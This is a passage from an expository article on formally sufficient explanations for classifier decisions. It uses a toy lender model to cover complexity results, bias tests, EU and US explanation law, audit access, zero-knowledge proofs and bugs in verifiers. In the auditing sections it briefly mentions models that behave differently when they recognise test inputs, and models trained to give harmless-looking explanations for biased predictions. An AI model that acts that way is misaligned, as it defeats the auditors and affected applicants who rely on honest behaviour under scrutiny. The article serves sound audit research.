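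The classifier outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all the features in an extra list are on. If the formula has a solution, fixing the right copies gives a short explanation with high precision. If it has none, a high-precision explanation must fix nearly all the extra features, and we can make that list very long. An algorithm that found an explanation reasonably close to the smallest size would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution.

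Even approximating the size of the smallest explanation is therefore hard. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation within a factor of d^(1−a) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and a is any constant above zero. Returning all d features already guarantees a factor of d, so such an algorithm can't do much better than that in the worst case. The result holds even if we accept a gap in precision.

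The problem in Anchors is almost the same. If yes-or-no features are uniform and independent, each condition halves a rule's coverage, so the rule with the most coverage is also the shortest. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that their hardness results also apply to many of the other distributions that Anchors might use.

### Trees and linear classifiers

Exact precision is easy to compute for decision trees, but finding explanations for them can still be hard. Arenas and colleagues proved that finding a smallest explanation is hard at every fixed τ. They also proved that if users can choose τ below 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a subset-minimal explanation unless P equals NP. Izza and colleagues had left both questions open. The second result is more surprising, because subset-minimal explanations of trees are easy to find under entailment. They are harder to find under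 a precision threshold because fixing another feature can lower precision, so testing features one at a time isn't enough.

*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) extended the approximation result to trees by showing that it is NP-hard to distinguish a tree that has a very small and very precise explanation from one where even moderately precise explanations include almost all the features.

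Monotone trees are an exception. A classifier is monotone if switching a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. The lender's rule is monotone if we code favourable answers as 1. To explain an approval, we can free every unfavourable feature at the start, because fixing one can only lower precision. Fixing any of the remaining favourable features never lowers precision, so the deletion algorithm works again. Arenas and colleagues proved that subset-minimal explanations are easy to find for monotone trees, and for other monotone models whose completions are easy to count.

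For a linear classifier, the ranking by points still gives the most precise set of each size. If we have to choose between fixing a feature worth 3 points and one worth 1, fixing the first is at least as good whatever value the other takes. Only the counting is hard, and sampling can approximate it. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel showed in 2025 that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a relaxed version of the problem for linear classifiers. Koriche and colleagues describe this as the main positive result so far.

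### Guarantees that hold on average

Giving up the guarantee for each individual input also makes the search easier. Koriche and colleagues describe one such method, by Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), which trains a decision tree to imitate the classifier and uses the conditions on an input's path through the tree as the explanation. If the tree rarely disagrees with the classifier, most randomly drawn inputs get a precise explanation. Learning the tree takes polynomial time, and its depth depends on how many features are needed, on average, to guarantee the classifier's predictions.

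Some inputs can still get very bad explanations. A tree that approves everyone with a high income agrees with the lender on 15 of the 16 points in feature space. But for the one high earner the lender rejects, the tree's path explains the rejection by "high income", which has a precision of 1/8.

Bassan and colleagues average the precision itself over all inputs, which gives one global explanation for the whole classifier. To see why this average can't fall when we fix another feature, group the inputs by their values for the fixed features. If a share p of a group is approved, two random members get the same decision with probability

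$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The average precision is the average of this quantity over the groups, weighted by their size. Fixing another feature splits each group, and the group's original p is the weighted average of the new groups' values of p. Because the curve p² + (1 − p)² bends upwards, its weighted average over the new groups is at least its value for the original group.

For example, seven of the eight possible high earners are approved. If we also fix debt, all four with low debt are approved, as are three of the four with high debt. The precision for an approved applicant with high debt drops from 0.875 to 0.75. But it rises from 0.875 to 1 for those with low debt and from 0.125 to 0.25 for the rejected applicant, so the average over the high earners rises from 0.78 to 0.81. The table shows the averages over all 16 points.

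| Fixed features | Average precision |
|---|---|
| none | 0.508 |
| income | 0.891 |
| income, debt | 0.906 |
| income, debt, employment | 0.938 |
| all four | 1 |

With τ = 0.90, income and debt form a subset-minimal global explanation. The deletion algorithm can find it because the average never falls as features are added. The whole computation takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If D is a fixed dataset, it also takes polynomial time for any other classifier that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, because the average is then a finite sum over pairs of rows.

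Bassan and colleagues prove that the corresponding task for a single prediction remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even on a fixed dataset. Smallest explanations are also easier to approximate globally. If the features are independent, an algorithm that adds the most useful feature at each step finds a global explanation within a constant factor of the smallest size on a fixed dataset. For a single prediction, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P equals NP, even if the dataset has one row. The paper leaves open whether the minimality guarantees hold if we only estimate the average by sampling.

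The averaging makes global explanations easier, and without it they can be harder than local ones. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking whether a set is sufficient for every input is coNP-hard even for linear classifiers. For one input, we know how many points the fixed features contribute, but for all inputs we have to find out whether any combination of their values brings the total close enough to the threshold for the free features to change the decision. The strict global standard also allows only one minimal explanation, which contains every feature that ever affects a decision (all four in the lender's case).

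The next table covers yes-or-no features. "Easy" means polynomial time, and exact precision refers to the uniform distribution.

| Task | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check entailment | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Check that k changes can't flip the prediction | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Compute exact precision | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |
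| Estimate precision within a fixed error | easy | easy | easy |
| Find a subset-minimal set, entailment | easy | easy | one coNP check per feature |
| Find a smallest set, entailment | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal set, precision ≥ τ | NP-hard | easy apart from counting | NP-hard |
| Find a smallest set, precision ≥ τ | NP-complete | easy apart from counting | NPᴾᴾ-hard |
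| Find a subset-minimal set, average precision on a fixed dataset | easy | easy | easy |

### Hardness in theory and in practice

If a problem is hard, every algorithm for it is probably slow on some large classifiers, but these may not include the classifiers that people train. According to Izza and colleagues, finding an abductive explanation is hard in theory but efficient in practice for decision lists, random forests and other tree ensembles. Finding a smallest probabilistic explanation for a decision tree is also hard in theory, but a solver can find the right size by binary search, so the number of solver calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Arenas and colleagues also solved practical cases with SAT solvers.

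Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis is a limitation and suggest looking for properties of a model that better predict the difficulty in practice. Arenas and colleagues found one such property for trees, the number of features a branch shares with the rest of the tree. If this number stays below a fixed limit for every branch, both smallest and subset-minimal probabilistic explanations are easy to find.

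Worst cases matter more if somebody builds a classifier to be hard to explain. Using only the AND and NOT neurons, they can build a network that changes its prediction only when its input solves a difficult logical formula. If the formula has very few solutions, sampling will almost certainly miss them, and a solver may run out of time before it finds one.

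## Which audit claims need which standard?

Checking entailment can take far more computation than estimating precision, so an auditor should work out what a claim means before choosing a test. "Every high earner gets a loan" covers all of feature space, and one rejected high earner refutes it. "Nearly all high earners get a loan" covers a population, which the auditor has to know, and it can still be true if a few high earners are rejected. "A small change would not have altered the outcome" covers only the inputs near one applicant.

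The table applies claims like these to the lender. It uses the applicant with all four favourable features and the population in which 99% of high earners have jobs, while debt and citizenship are each decided by a coin flip.

| Claim | What to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every high earner gets a loan | "high income" under entailment | false |
| Citizenship could not have changed this applicant's decision | the other three features under entailment | true |
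| Citizenship never changes a decision | the other three features under entailment, for every input | false |
| Nearly all high earners get a loan | precision of "high income" in the population | true (99.75%) |
| Changing one or two of debt, employment and citizenship would not have altered this applicant's decision | "high income" within distance 2 | true |
| Citizens and non-citizens with high incomes get loans at similar rates | approval rates in each group | true (100% and 99.5%) |

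### Could a protected feature have changed the decision?

A protected feature is one that a classifier shouldn't use, such as gender or ethnicity. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could have reversed it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its abductive explanations contains at least one protected feature. If citizenship is the lender's only protected feature, the test gives these results:

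| Applicant | Decision | Abductive explanations | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| high income, low debt, employed, citizen | approve | high income and low debt; high income and employed; high income and citizen | no |
| high income, high debt, unemployed, citizen | approve | high income and citizen | yes |
| high income, high debt, unemployed, not a citizen | reject | high debt, unemployed and not a citizen | yes |
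| low income, high debt, unemployed, not a citizen | reject | low income; high debt, unemployed and not a citizen | no |

If an abductive explanation contains no protected features, changing only those features cannot reverse the decision, because entailment guarantees the same decision for every input that matches the explanation. Conversely, if no change to the protected features can reverse the decision, fixing all the unprotected features is enough to guarantee it. Dropping the unnecessary ones then leaves an abductive explanation without any protected features.

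An auditor can test one decision without finding any explanations, by fixing all the unprotected features and checking whether they entail the decision. This takes one extra run of the classifier if citizenship is the only protected feature, and at most 1,023 if there are ten yes-or-no protected features.

Changing protected features one at a time can miss bias. In one of the paper's examples, a college admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected. Bob is a man with good grades who failed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The college would still admit him if he were female or if he came from a poorer town, but not if he were a woman from a poorer town. His two explanations are "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich hometown". Each contains a protected feature, so the test correctly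 finds bias, even though they share no protected feature.

Darwiche and Hirth call a classifier biased if at least one of its decisions is biased. Even an unbiased decision can be enough to prove that the classifier is biased. Our applicant's approval is unbiased, but one of its explanations is "high income and citizen". Because that explanation is minimal, high income alone doesn't guarantee approval, so the lender would reject some high earner without citizenship. The lender would approve the same person if they were a citizen, so that rejection is biased. However, one decision's explanations can't show that the whole classifier is unbiased. If an applicant has a low income and low debt, the only explanation for the rejection is "low income", which doesn't mention citizenship even though it affects other decisions.

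*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out that a decision can have too many explanations to list. An incomplete list can mislead. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that outputs 1 if X and Z are both on, or if Y is on and Z is off. When all three are on, both "X and Z" and "X and Y" explain the output, but an earlier algorithm could miss "X and Y". If Z is protected, an auditor who saw only "X and Z" would call the decision biased, even though changing Z leaves the output at 1.

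They compute the complete reason directly, without listing the explanations it joins. Once the classifier is compiled into a suitable logical circuit, this takes time proportional to the circuit's size. The auditor then replaces every unprotected condition in the complete reason with "true". For our applicant, "high income and at least one of low debt, employment or citizenship" becomes true regardless of citizenship, so the decision is unbiased. For the unemployed citizen in debt, "high income and citizen" becomes "citizen", so the decision depends on citizenship.

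### Why high precision is not enough

The proof fails if the explanation can have exceptions. For example, the lender approved the unemployed high earner in debt because of citizenship. The explanation "high income" has a precision of 0.9975, so it passes at τ = 0.95 and at τ = 0.99. It contains no protected feature, so an auditor who used it in the bias test would clear the decision. But changing this person's citizenship reverses the decision, and the threshold allows that exception.

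Out of 100,000 high earners, 1,000 are unemployed, and 500 of those are also in debt. The lender decides these 500 cases by citizenship, approving the 250 citizens and rejecting the 250 non-citizens. Only the rejected people count as exceptions to the explanation "high income", so an exception rate of 0.25% hides a bias that affects 0.5% of high earners.

The problem gets worse when the protected group is small. Suppose only 5% of high earners are non-citizens, again independently of debt and employment. Citizenship still decides the outcome for 500 people, but only 25 of them are non-citizens, so the precision of "high income" rises to 0.99975, although the lender treats non-citizens exactly as before. Even a complete ban can pass. Suppose another lender approves every high-earning citizen and rejects all non-citizens. If 4% of high earners are non-citizens, "high income" has a precision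 of 0.96.

A higher threshold would catch some of these cases, but to choose one, the auditor would need to know how rare the affected people are. A threshold for average precision has the same weakness. Under the uniform distribution, fixing income, debt and employment in the lender's model gives an average precision of 0.938, so this set of features passes at τ = 0.90 even though it leaves out citizenship. The set would fail the strict global standard that Bassan and colleagues describe, which requires the same features to be sufficient for every input. A set that consists of all the unprotected features meets that standard exactly when the classifier is unbiased.

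The test for a single decision needs a guarantee without exceptions, but not over the whole feature space. It compares only inputs that differ in protected features, so a distance-restricted explanation also works if ε is large enough to cover changes to all of them. A distance limit is less suitable for finding bias elsewhere in the classifier. Within distance 2, our applicant's only minimal explanation is "high income", so the evidence about citizenship is lost.

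### When the counterexample never happens

Entailment can mislead in the other direction, by flagging bias that affects no real applicant. Suppose the lender counts only wages as income, so that every high earner has a job. The classifier then approves all real high earners and rejects all low earners, so citizenship never changes a decision. But "high income and citizen" is still an abductive explanation over the whole feature space, so the classifier still fails the bias test. An auditor who reported that the lender turns away non-citizens because of their citizenship would be wrong about every real applicant. The auditor could accurately report that the classifier contains an unused citizenship condition, which could matter if the lender began to count investment income.

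A test of one decision can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a medical classifier labels pregnant patients high-risk unless their record lists them as male. Changing only a pregnant woman's recorded sex reverses the label, so the test finds bias, even though the test compares her with a pregnant man.

Domain constraints can exclude such inputs, but they can also hide real bias. Suppose all citizens have a national identity number and nobody else does. If we add this as a constraint, no two possible inputs differ only in citizenship. A classifier that rejects every non-citizen would then pass the test, because there is no otherwise identical citizen to compare a rejected applicant with.

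### What happens to most people with the same explanation?

If a lender says that its stated reason predicts what happens to most applicants like this one, the auditor needs a measurement on a population. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two such measures. If e(x) is the explanation given for input x and μ is the distribution of inputs in actual use, they are

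$$\text{consistency}(x) = \Pr_{z \sim \mu}\left[\, f(z) = f(x) \mid e(z) = e(x) \,\right]$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(x) = \Pr_{z \sim \mu}\left[\, f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ matches } e(x) \,\right]$$

Consistency is measured over the people who receive the same explanation, and sufficiency is measured over everyone the explanation fits. For a rule, sufficiency equals precision when D is μ. Averaging either measure over all inputs gives a score for the whole explanation system.

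Consistency and sufficiency can differ for the lender. Suppose it tells every approved high earner "high income" and every rejected one "high debt, unemployed and not a citizen". Everyone who hears "high income" got a loan, so consistency is 1. But 0.25% of people with high incomes didn't get one, so sufficiency is 0.9975. A customer who hears "high income" will probably apply it to anyone with a high income, so sufficiency is the right measure for the lender's claim.

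Dasgupta and colleagues show a larger gap with two anchors for the same person in *adult*, the income dataset. The software gave the anchor with a threshold of 0.5 to 2,364 test rows, all with the same prediction. But the anchor also fitted rows that had received other explanations, and 389 of the 7,438 rows it fitted had the opposite prediction, so its sufficiency was 0.95. The anchor with a threshold of 0.95 was narrower. The software gave it to 53 rows, all with the same prediction, but it fitted 1,690, of which 35 were exceptions, so its sufficiency was 0.98. An auditor who checked only the people who had received each explanation would have found no exceptions to either anchor.

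The researchers estimate average sufficiency from a sample of inputs. For each input, they find the other sampled inputs that match its explanation and check how many get the same prediction. An explanation that matches no other sampled input scores zero, so the estimate is too low when explanations are very specific. In one test, they explained decision trees' predictions using the trees themselves, which makes the true sufficiency exactly 1. A small sample gave an accurate estimate for a tree with 64 leaves, but a tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 rows for the estimate to reach 0.9. When they explained film reviews by highlighting every word, the estimate was 0, although the true value was again 1.

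Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every input gets a different explanation, there are cases in which no finite sample can distinguish a system with a sufficiency of 1 from one with 0.5. Long entailed explanations can have this problem. A list of 500 pixels may fit no other image in the dataset, so an auditor couldn't confirm or refute it from observed predictions and would need a proof.

The result also depends on who is in the population. The paper's example is an animal classifier whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia. The researchers also ran an experiment that divided *adult* into two groups with different shares of high earners. Of four methods, Anchors had the best consistency in one group (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885). In our lender example, if the share of high earners without jobs rises from 1% to 10%, the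 sufficiency of "high income" falls from 0.9975 to 0.975, although the classifier hasn't changed. The entailed explanation "high income and low debt" is unaffected.

An average over everyone can also hide a group for which the explanation is much less reliable. "High income" predicts approval 99.5% of the time among high earners who are non-citizens, but only half the time among those who are also unemployed. If the claim concerns a particular group, the auditor should measure sufficiency within that group.

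### Would a small change have altered the outcome?

The claim "small changes would not have affected your approval" needs a distance bound and must also specify which features may change. With income fixed, changing any two other features would not reverse our applicant's approval, but a drop in income alone would. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on whether the lender treats income as fixed.

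A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that gets a different decision. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that every closer input must therefore keep the original decision. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that $2,000 more income would have been enough, and this is the closest such change, no smaller change of any kind would have worked. But many methods only search for a close input, so a smaller change might also have worked. To rule that out, the auditor needs a proof that covers every closer input.

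Random tests of nearby inputs may be enough if the lender worries only about occasional typing errors, but not if an applicant might choose the one change that reverses the decision, such as reporting an income a few dollars higher.

### A disparity that no explanation shows

Suppose the lender simplifies its rule and approves everyone with a high income, and that 60% of citizens and 30% of non-citizens have high incomes. The lender then approves citizens twice as often as non-citizens. The explanation for every approval is "high income" and for every rejection "low income". Each explanation entails its decision, is minimal, and has a precision of 1 under any distribution. Changing citizenship alone never changes a decision, so the classifier passes every bias test based on sufficient reasons.

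The disparity only shows up when an auditor compares approval rates. The lender's original rule approves 100% of high-earning citizens and 99.5% of high-earning non-citizens. A comparison of approval rates could easily miss a gap that small, but the bias test finds people whose citizenship decided the result. An audit for discrimination therefore needs both the comparison and the bias test.

Darwiche and Hirth include zip codes in their examples of protected features, so an auditor can also run the bias test on features that may stand in for ethnicity. This works when the stand-in has no legitimate use. If the auditor treated income as protected, every decision under the simplified rule would count as biased, even though lenders have an obvious reason to consider income. Whether that reason justifies the disparity is a legal and moral question that no standard of sufficiency can answer.

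### What does the law ask for?

The main EU and US rules on explaining credit decisions don't set a standard of sufficiency. They don't specify a precision threshold or a distance, or require an explanation to have no exceptions.

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court that referred the case said the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

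The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Its main purpose is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision.

These requirements can conflict. A person can't easily contest a rejection if the explanation also fits people who were successful, which favours entailment or at least high precision. But an entailed explanation with dozens of conditions may not be concise. The Court also suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far changes in the person's data would have led to a different result. This is closest to a claim about a neighbourhood, but the Court didn't specify how large the changes should be or whether several features should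 change together.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role of certain high-risk AI systems in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision is based on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, but Article 86 doesn't define what makes an explanation meaningful.

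Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. It didn't postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so it is unclear whether a rejected applicant can rely on the right before December 2027. Applicants assessed by older systems may have to wait longer, because the amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, generally exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then unless the design later changes significantly.

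In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send adverse-action notices to people they turn down. Regulation B, which implements the act, entitles applicants to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* notes that lenders remain responsible for adverse-action notices when another company supplies the model. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended the regulation in 2026, effective 21 July. The CFPB's summary, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists changes on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none on adverse-action notices.

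A principal reason doesn't have to be sufficient. The lender could tell the rejected high earner that the reason was "high debt". Lower debt would have led to approval, so the reason is useful to the applicant. But the lender approves three of the eight possible applicants with high debt, so the reason's uniform precision is only 0.625. An auditor who tested the notice for entailment would be testing a claim the lender didn't make.

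The changes on disparate impact affect the case where approval rates differ but no decision depends on citizenship. Disparate impact means that a policy that is neutral on its face has a worse effect on a protected group. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains that the new rule means lenders aren't liable for disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau acknowledges that the Fair Housing Act and state disparate impact laws remain unchanged, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A mortgage lender may therefore still need to compare approval rates, even if it can prove that no protected feature ever changed a decision.

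## What can an auditor verify with the access and tools available?

To apply a standard, an auditor needs enough access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, auditors can choose inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access adds information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as code, documentation and training data.

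The table lists what an auditor needs to test a claim about a set of fixed features.

| Claim | To confirm it | To refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision is at least τ, by sampling | queries and an agreed D | the same |
| Precision is at least τ, exactly | the model's structure and weights, an agreed D and a way to count | the same |
| No counterexample in feature space | the structure and weights, an agreed feature space and a solver | one counterexample and one query |
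| No counterexample within ε | the structure and weights, the original input, a norm, ε and a verifier | one counterexample within ε and one query |

Very small feature spaces are an exception. Sixteen queries cover every possible input to our lender's classifier. For larger models, Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything without further assumptions. For sampling, the assumption is that the samples are drawn independently from D.

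Refuting entailment takes far less access than proving it. A rejected high earner with a copy of their application can disprove "every high earner gets a loan" without seeing any of the lender's software.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, another 2024 work on audits, is more favourable to queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Inspecting weights lacks this advantage, because an auditor who receives a file of weights still has to establish that the lender uses that model, for example by comparing its outputs with those of the live system. The weights may also be only part of the system. If staff reject every applicant under 21 after the classifier has run, an explanation that entails the classifier's approval doesn't entail a loan. A thorough audit therefore needs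 both black-box access and the weights.

Developers may refuse to share a model's weights to protect trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors analyze the model through a remote interface that prevents copying, or inviting them to work on site. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Any of these arrangements would suit a solver check, since the auditor needs only the solver's result.

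In *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025) compute abductive explanations from samples of a model's behaviour. An auditor can use this method without access to the model's weights, but the explanations are proven only for the sampled inputs.

### Who supplies the distribution?

The lender usually knows more about its applicants than the auditor does, so it may offer to supply the data for a sampled test. Among high earners, let u be the share without jobs, d the share with high debt and n the share who aren't citizens. If these are independent, the precision of "high income" is

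$$1 - u \cdot d \cdot n$$

The table shows how the choice of applicants affects the result at τ = 0.95.

| High earners in the test | u | d | n | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the population used so far | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9975 | pass |
| a town after large layoffs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | fail |
| the same town, from branches with few non-citizens | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.96 | pass |
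| all combinations equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | fail |

The lender could pass just by choosing which branches' records to hand over, without falsifying any of them.

If an auditor requires the explanation to pass under every possible distribution, the requirement is the same as entailment for any τ above zero, because one possible distribution gives all its weight to the counterexample and makes precision zero. As a compromise, the parties could agree on upper limits for the shares. If u is at most 0.3, d at most 0.6 and n at most 0.5, the precision of "high income" is at least 0.91 whatever the exact shares are, as long as they are independent. Agreeing on three ranges is probably easier than agreeing on one distribution.

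Even with an agreed D, the result can depend on who draws the samples. Suppose an explanation falls short of the threshold but has a 5% chance of passing any one test. A lender that secretly repeats the test 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass to show the auditor. A model may also behave differently on inputs it can recognise as tests, so a sample with no failures is weaker evidence when the developer is uncooperative.

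### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to show that a company computed an explanation as specified. It explains predictions with LIME, which fits a linear model to points sampled around the input.

The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string that doesn't reveal the model's weights and can't later be matched to different ones. When a customer applies, the lender returns a decision, an explanation and a proof. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment to confirm that the same committed model produced both the decision and the explanation.

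The protocol also stops the lender from picking convenient samples. The lender commits to a secret random number, and the customer then sends another. The sum of the two determines which points LIME samples, so neither side can control the choice. An auditor could choose samples the same way when testing precision.

Yadav and colleagues tried this on three datasets with 14 to 23 features, using neural networks with two layers of 16 hidden units and random forests with five or six trees. With 300 samples per explanation, a proof for a neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. A variant of LIME that first looks for a nearby point with a different prediction took almost five minutes. The proof software can't handle floating-point numbers, so they rounded the networks' weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

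A valid proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly, but not that the features LIME picked are sufficient. Most LIME explanations on *adult* failed the 2019 solver test, and a lender could have produced a valid proof for each one. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that their system can't detect a model trained to give harmless-looking explanations for biased predictions. Committing to LIME's settings stops the lender from changing them for each customer, but the lender could still choose favourable ones at the start.

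In principle, similar methods could verify entailment. Zero-knowledge proofs exist for every statement that a short piece of secret evidence can establish. That evidence could be a solver's proof that no counterexample exists, and the lender would show that it holds such a proof for the committed model. For large classifiers, however, the solver's proof may be far too long, and *ExpProof* doesn't attempt to verify entailment.

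### Can the explainer be wrong?

Solver-based explanations are only as reliable as the software that computes them. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026) accepts that their formal guarantees matter only if people can check the explainers for bugs.

One such explainer is PyXAI, a Python library for models built from decision trees. Its developers advertise its explanations as correct, unlike those of LIME and SHAP. In 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested it in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* and reported many errors. PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, where they accept one bug and dispute most of the rest.

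The bug concerned tied votes in random forests, where each tree votes for a class. Suppose a forest has four trees and rejects an applicant when the vote is two against two. If the explainer treats ties as approvals, it misses every counterexample that depends on a tie and may call an explanation sufficient when it isn't. The developers fixed the bug. They say the study's own figures show such cases are infrequent, and they expect fewer ties in forests with more trees.

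The rest of the dispute is mostly about what counts as minimal. In the developers' example, a model approves a medicine for patients over 5 who are either no older than 30 or unvaccinated. The patient is 25 and unvaccinated. The critics fix exact values, so their only minimal explanation is "age 25". PyXAI uses the conditions in the trees and gives two explanations, "over 5 and no older than 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". The critics count the second as an error because age alone is enough. But the second explanation is also sufficient, and it applies to unvaccinated 60-year-olds, whom "age 25" doesn't cover.

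The developers are right that this isn't a failure of sufficiency. An auditor should therefore count insufficient explanations separately from those that are merely longer than one definition allows, because a single error rate for both would exaggerate the problem. Even a rare bug that produces insufficient explanations is serious in a tool that people use because its guarantee has no exceptions, since the user can't tell which explanations are affected.

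A solver's answer can also be correct for the explainer's version of a model but wrong for the original. PyXAI's *Release Notes* list a fix for incorrect predictions after a change in XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, and another for mishandled feature values in a similar library. An auditor can catch many such errors by comparing the two versions' predictions on the same inputs. Random inputs could easily miss ties and other rare cases, so the auditor should include some with feature values exactly at the trees' split thresholds.

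Verifiers for neural networks have had similar problems. In the 2023 round of an annual competition, the verifier Marabou, which VeriX uses to explain images, reported proving every property in one set of tests. The organisers later found these results unreliable because of a problem with an external solver. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) then built 26 networks containing 206 counterexamples that the usual searches don't find. Any reported proof of a property with one of these counterexamples must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, including Marabou.

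### Checking the result instead of the software

Some neural network verifiers, like SAT solvers, can produce a proof that no counterexample exists, which a separate and much simpler program then checks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that this helps because verifiers are too complex to prove correct, while a small checker may be simple enough.

The lender's point system (3 points for high income, 1 for each other favourable answer, at least 4 for approval) shows what such a proof can look like. To check "high income and low debt", let e and c be the points for employment and citizenship. A counterexample would have to satisfy

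$$3 + 1 + e + c \le 3, \qquad e \ge 0, \qquad c \ge 0$$

Adding the three inequalities gives 4 ≤ 3, which is impossible, so there is no counterexample. Anyone can check this sum without knowing how the solver found it. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a contradiction exists whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. A proof about a neural network needs many of these contradictions, because the verifier splits the problem into cases in which each neuron is either on or off.

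The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds results. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement that avoids rounding errors. Its developers also proved that its core is correct, and they believe no earlier checker for neural networks had such a proof.

To verify an abductive explanation, an auditor needs one proof that its features are sufficient together and, for each feature, one counterexample showing that it can't be dropped. The auditor can check the counterexamples with queries alone, but needs the model's weights to verify sufficiency.

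### From the proof to the deployed model

A correct proof applies only to the model the verifier received. Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round after nearly every step. In single precision, a common number format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. Adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. The order can depend on the hardware, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

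*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be correct about the real-number model and still be wrong about the deployed one. For ordinary rounding errors, an auditor could ask for a proof that every completion is far from the decision boundary. The explanation may then have to fix more features, and the proof may not help if a developer is trying to mislead the verifier. Another option is to deploy a model that uses only whole numbers, like the lender's point system, so that the real-number and deployed versions give the same answer.

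*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the organisers now check counterexamples by running the network in a fixed software environment. If a counterexample's output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Very close to the boundary, both tools may be right, because one result may hold for the mathematical network and the other for the program that runs it.

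Simplifying a model to make it easier to verify can open a much larger gap between the verified model and the original. One benchmark in the competition comes from a database system in which a first network decides which of several others to use. Verifiers couldn't easily handle that switch, so the benchmark uses a single larger network trained to do the same job. Proofs about this network don't cover the original system. Proofs about the simplified functions in FAME do apply to the original network, because those functions are guaranteed bounds on it.

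### What is feasible for language models?

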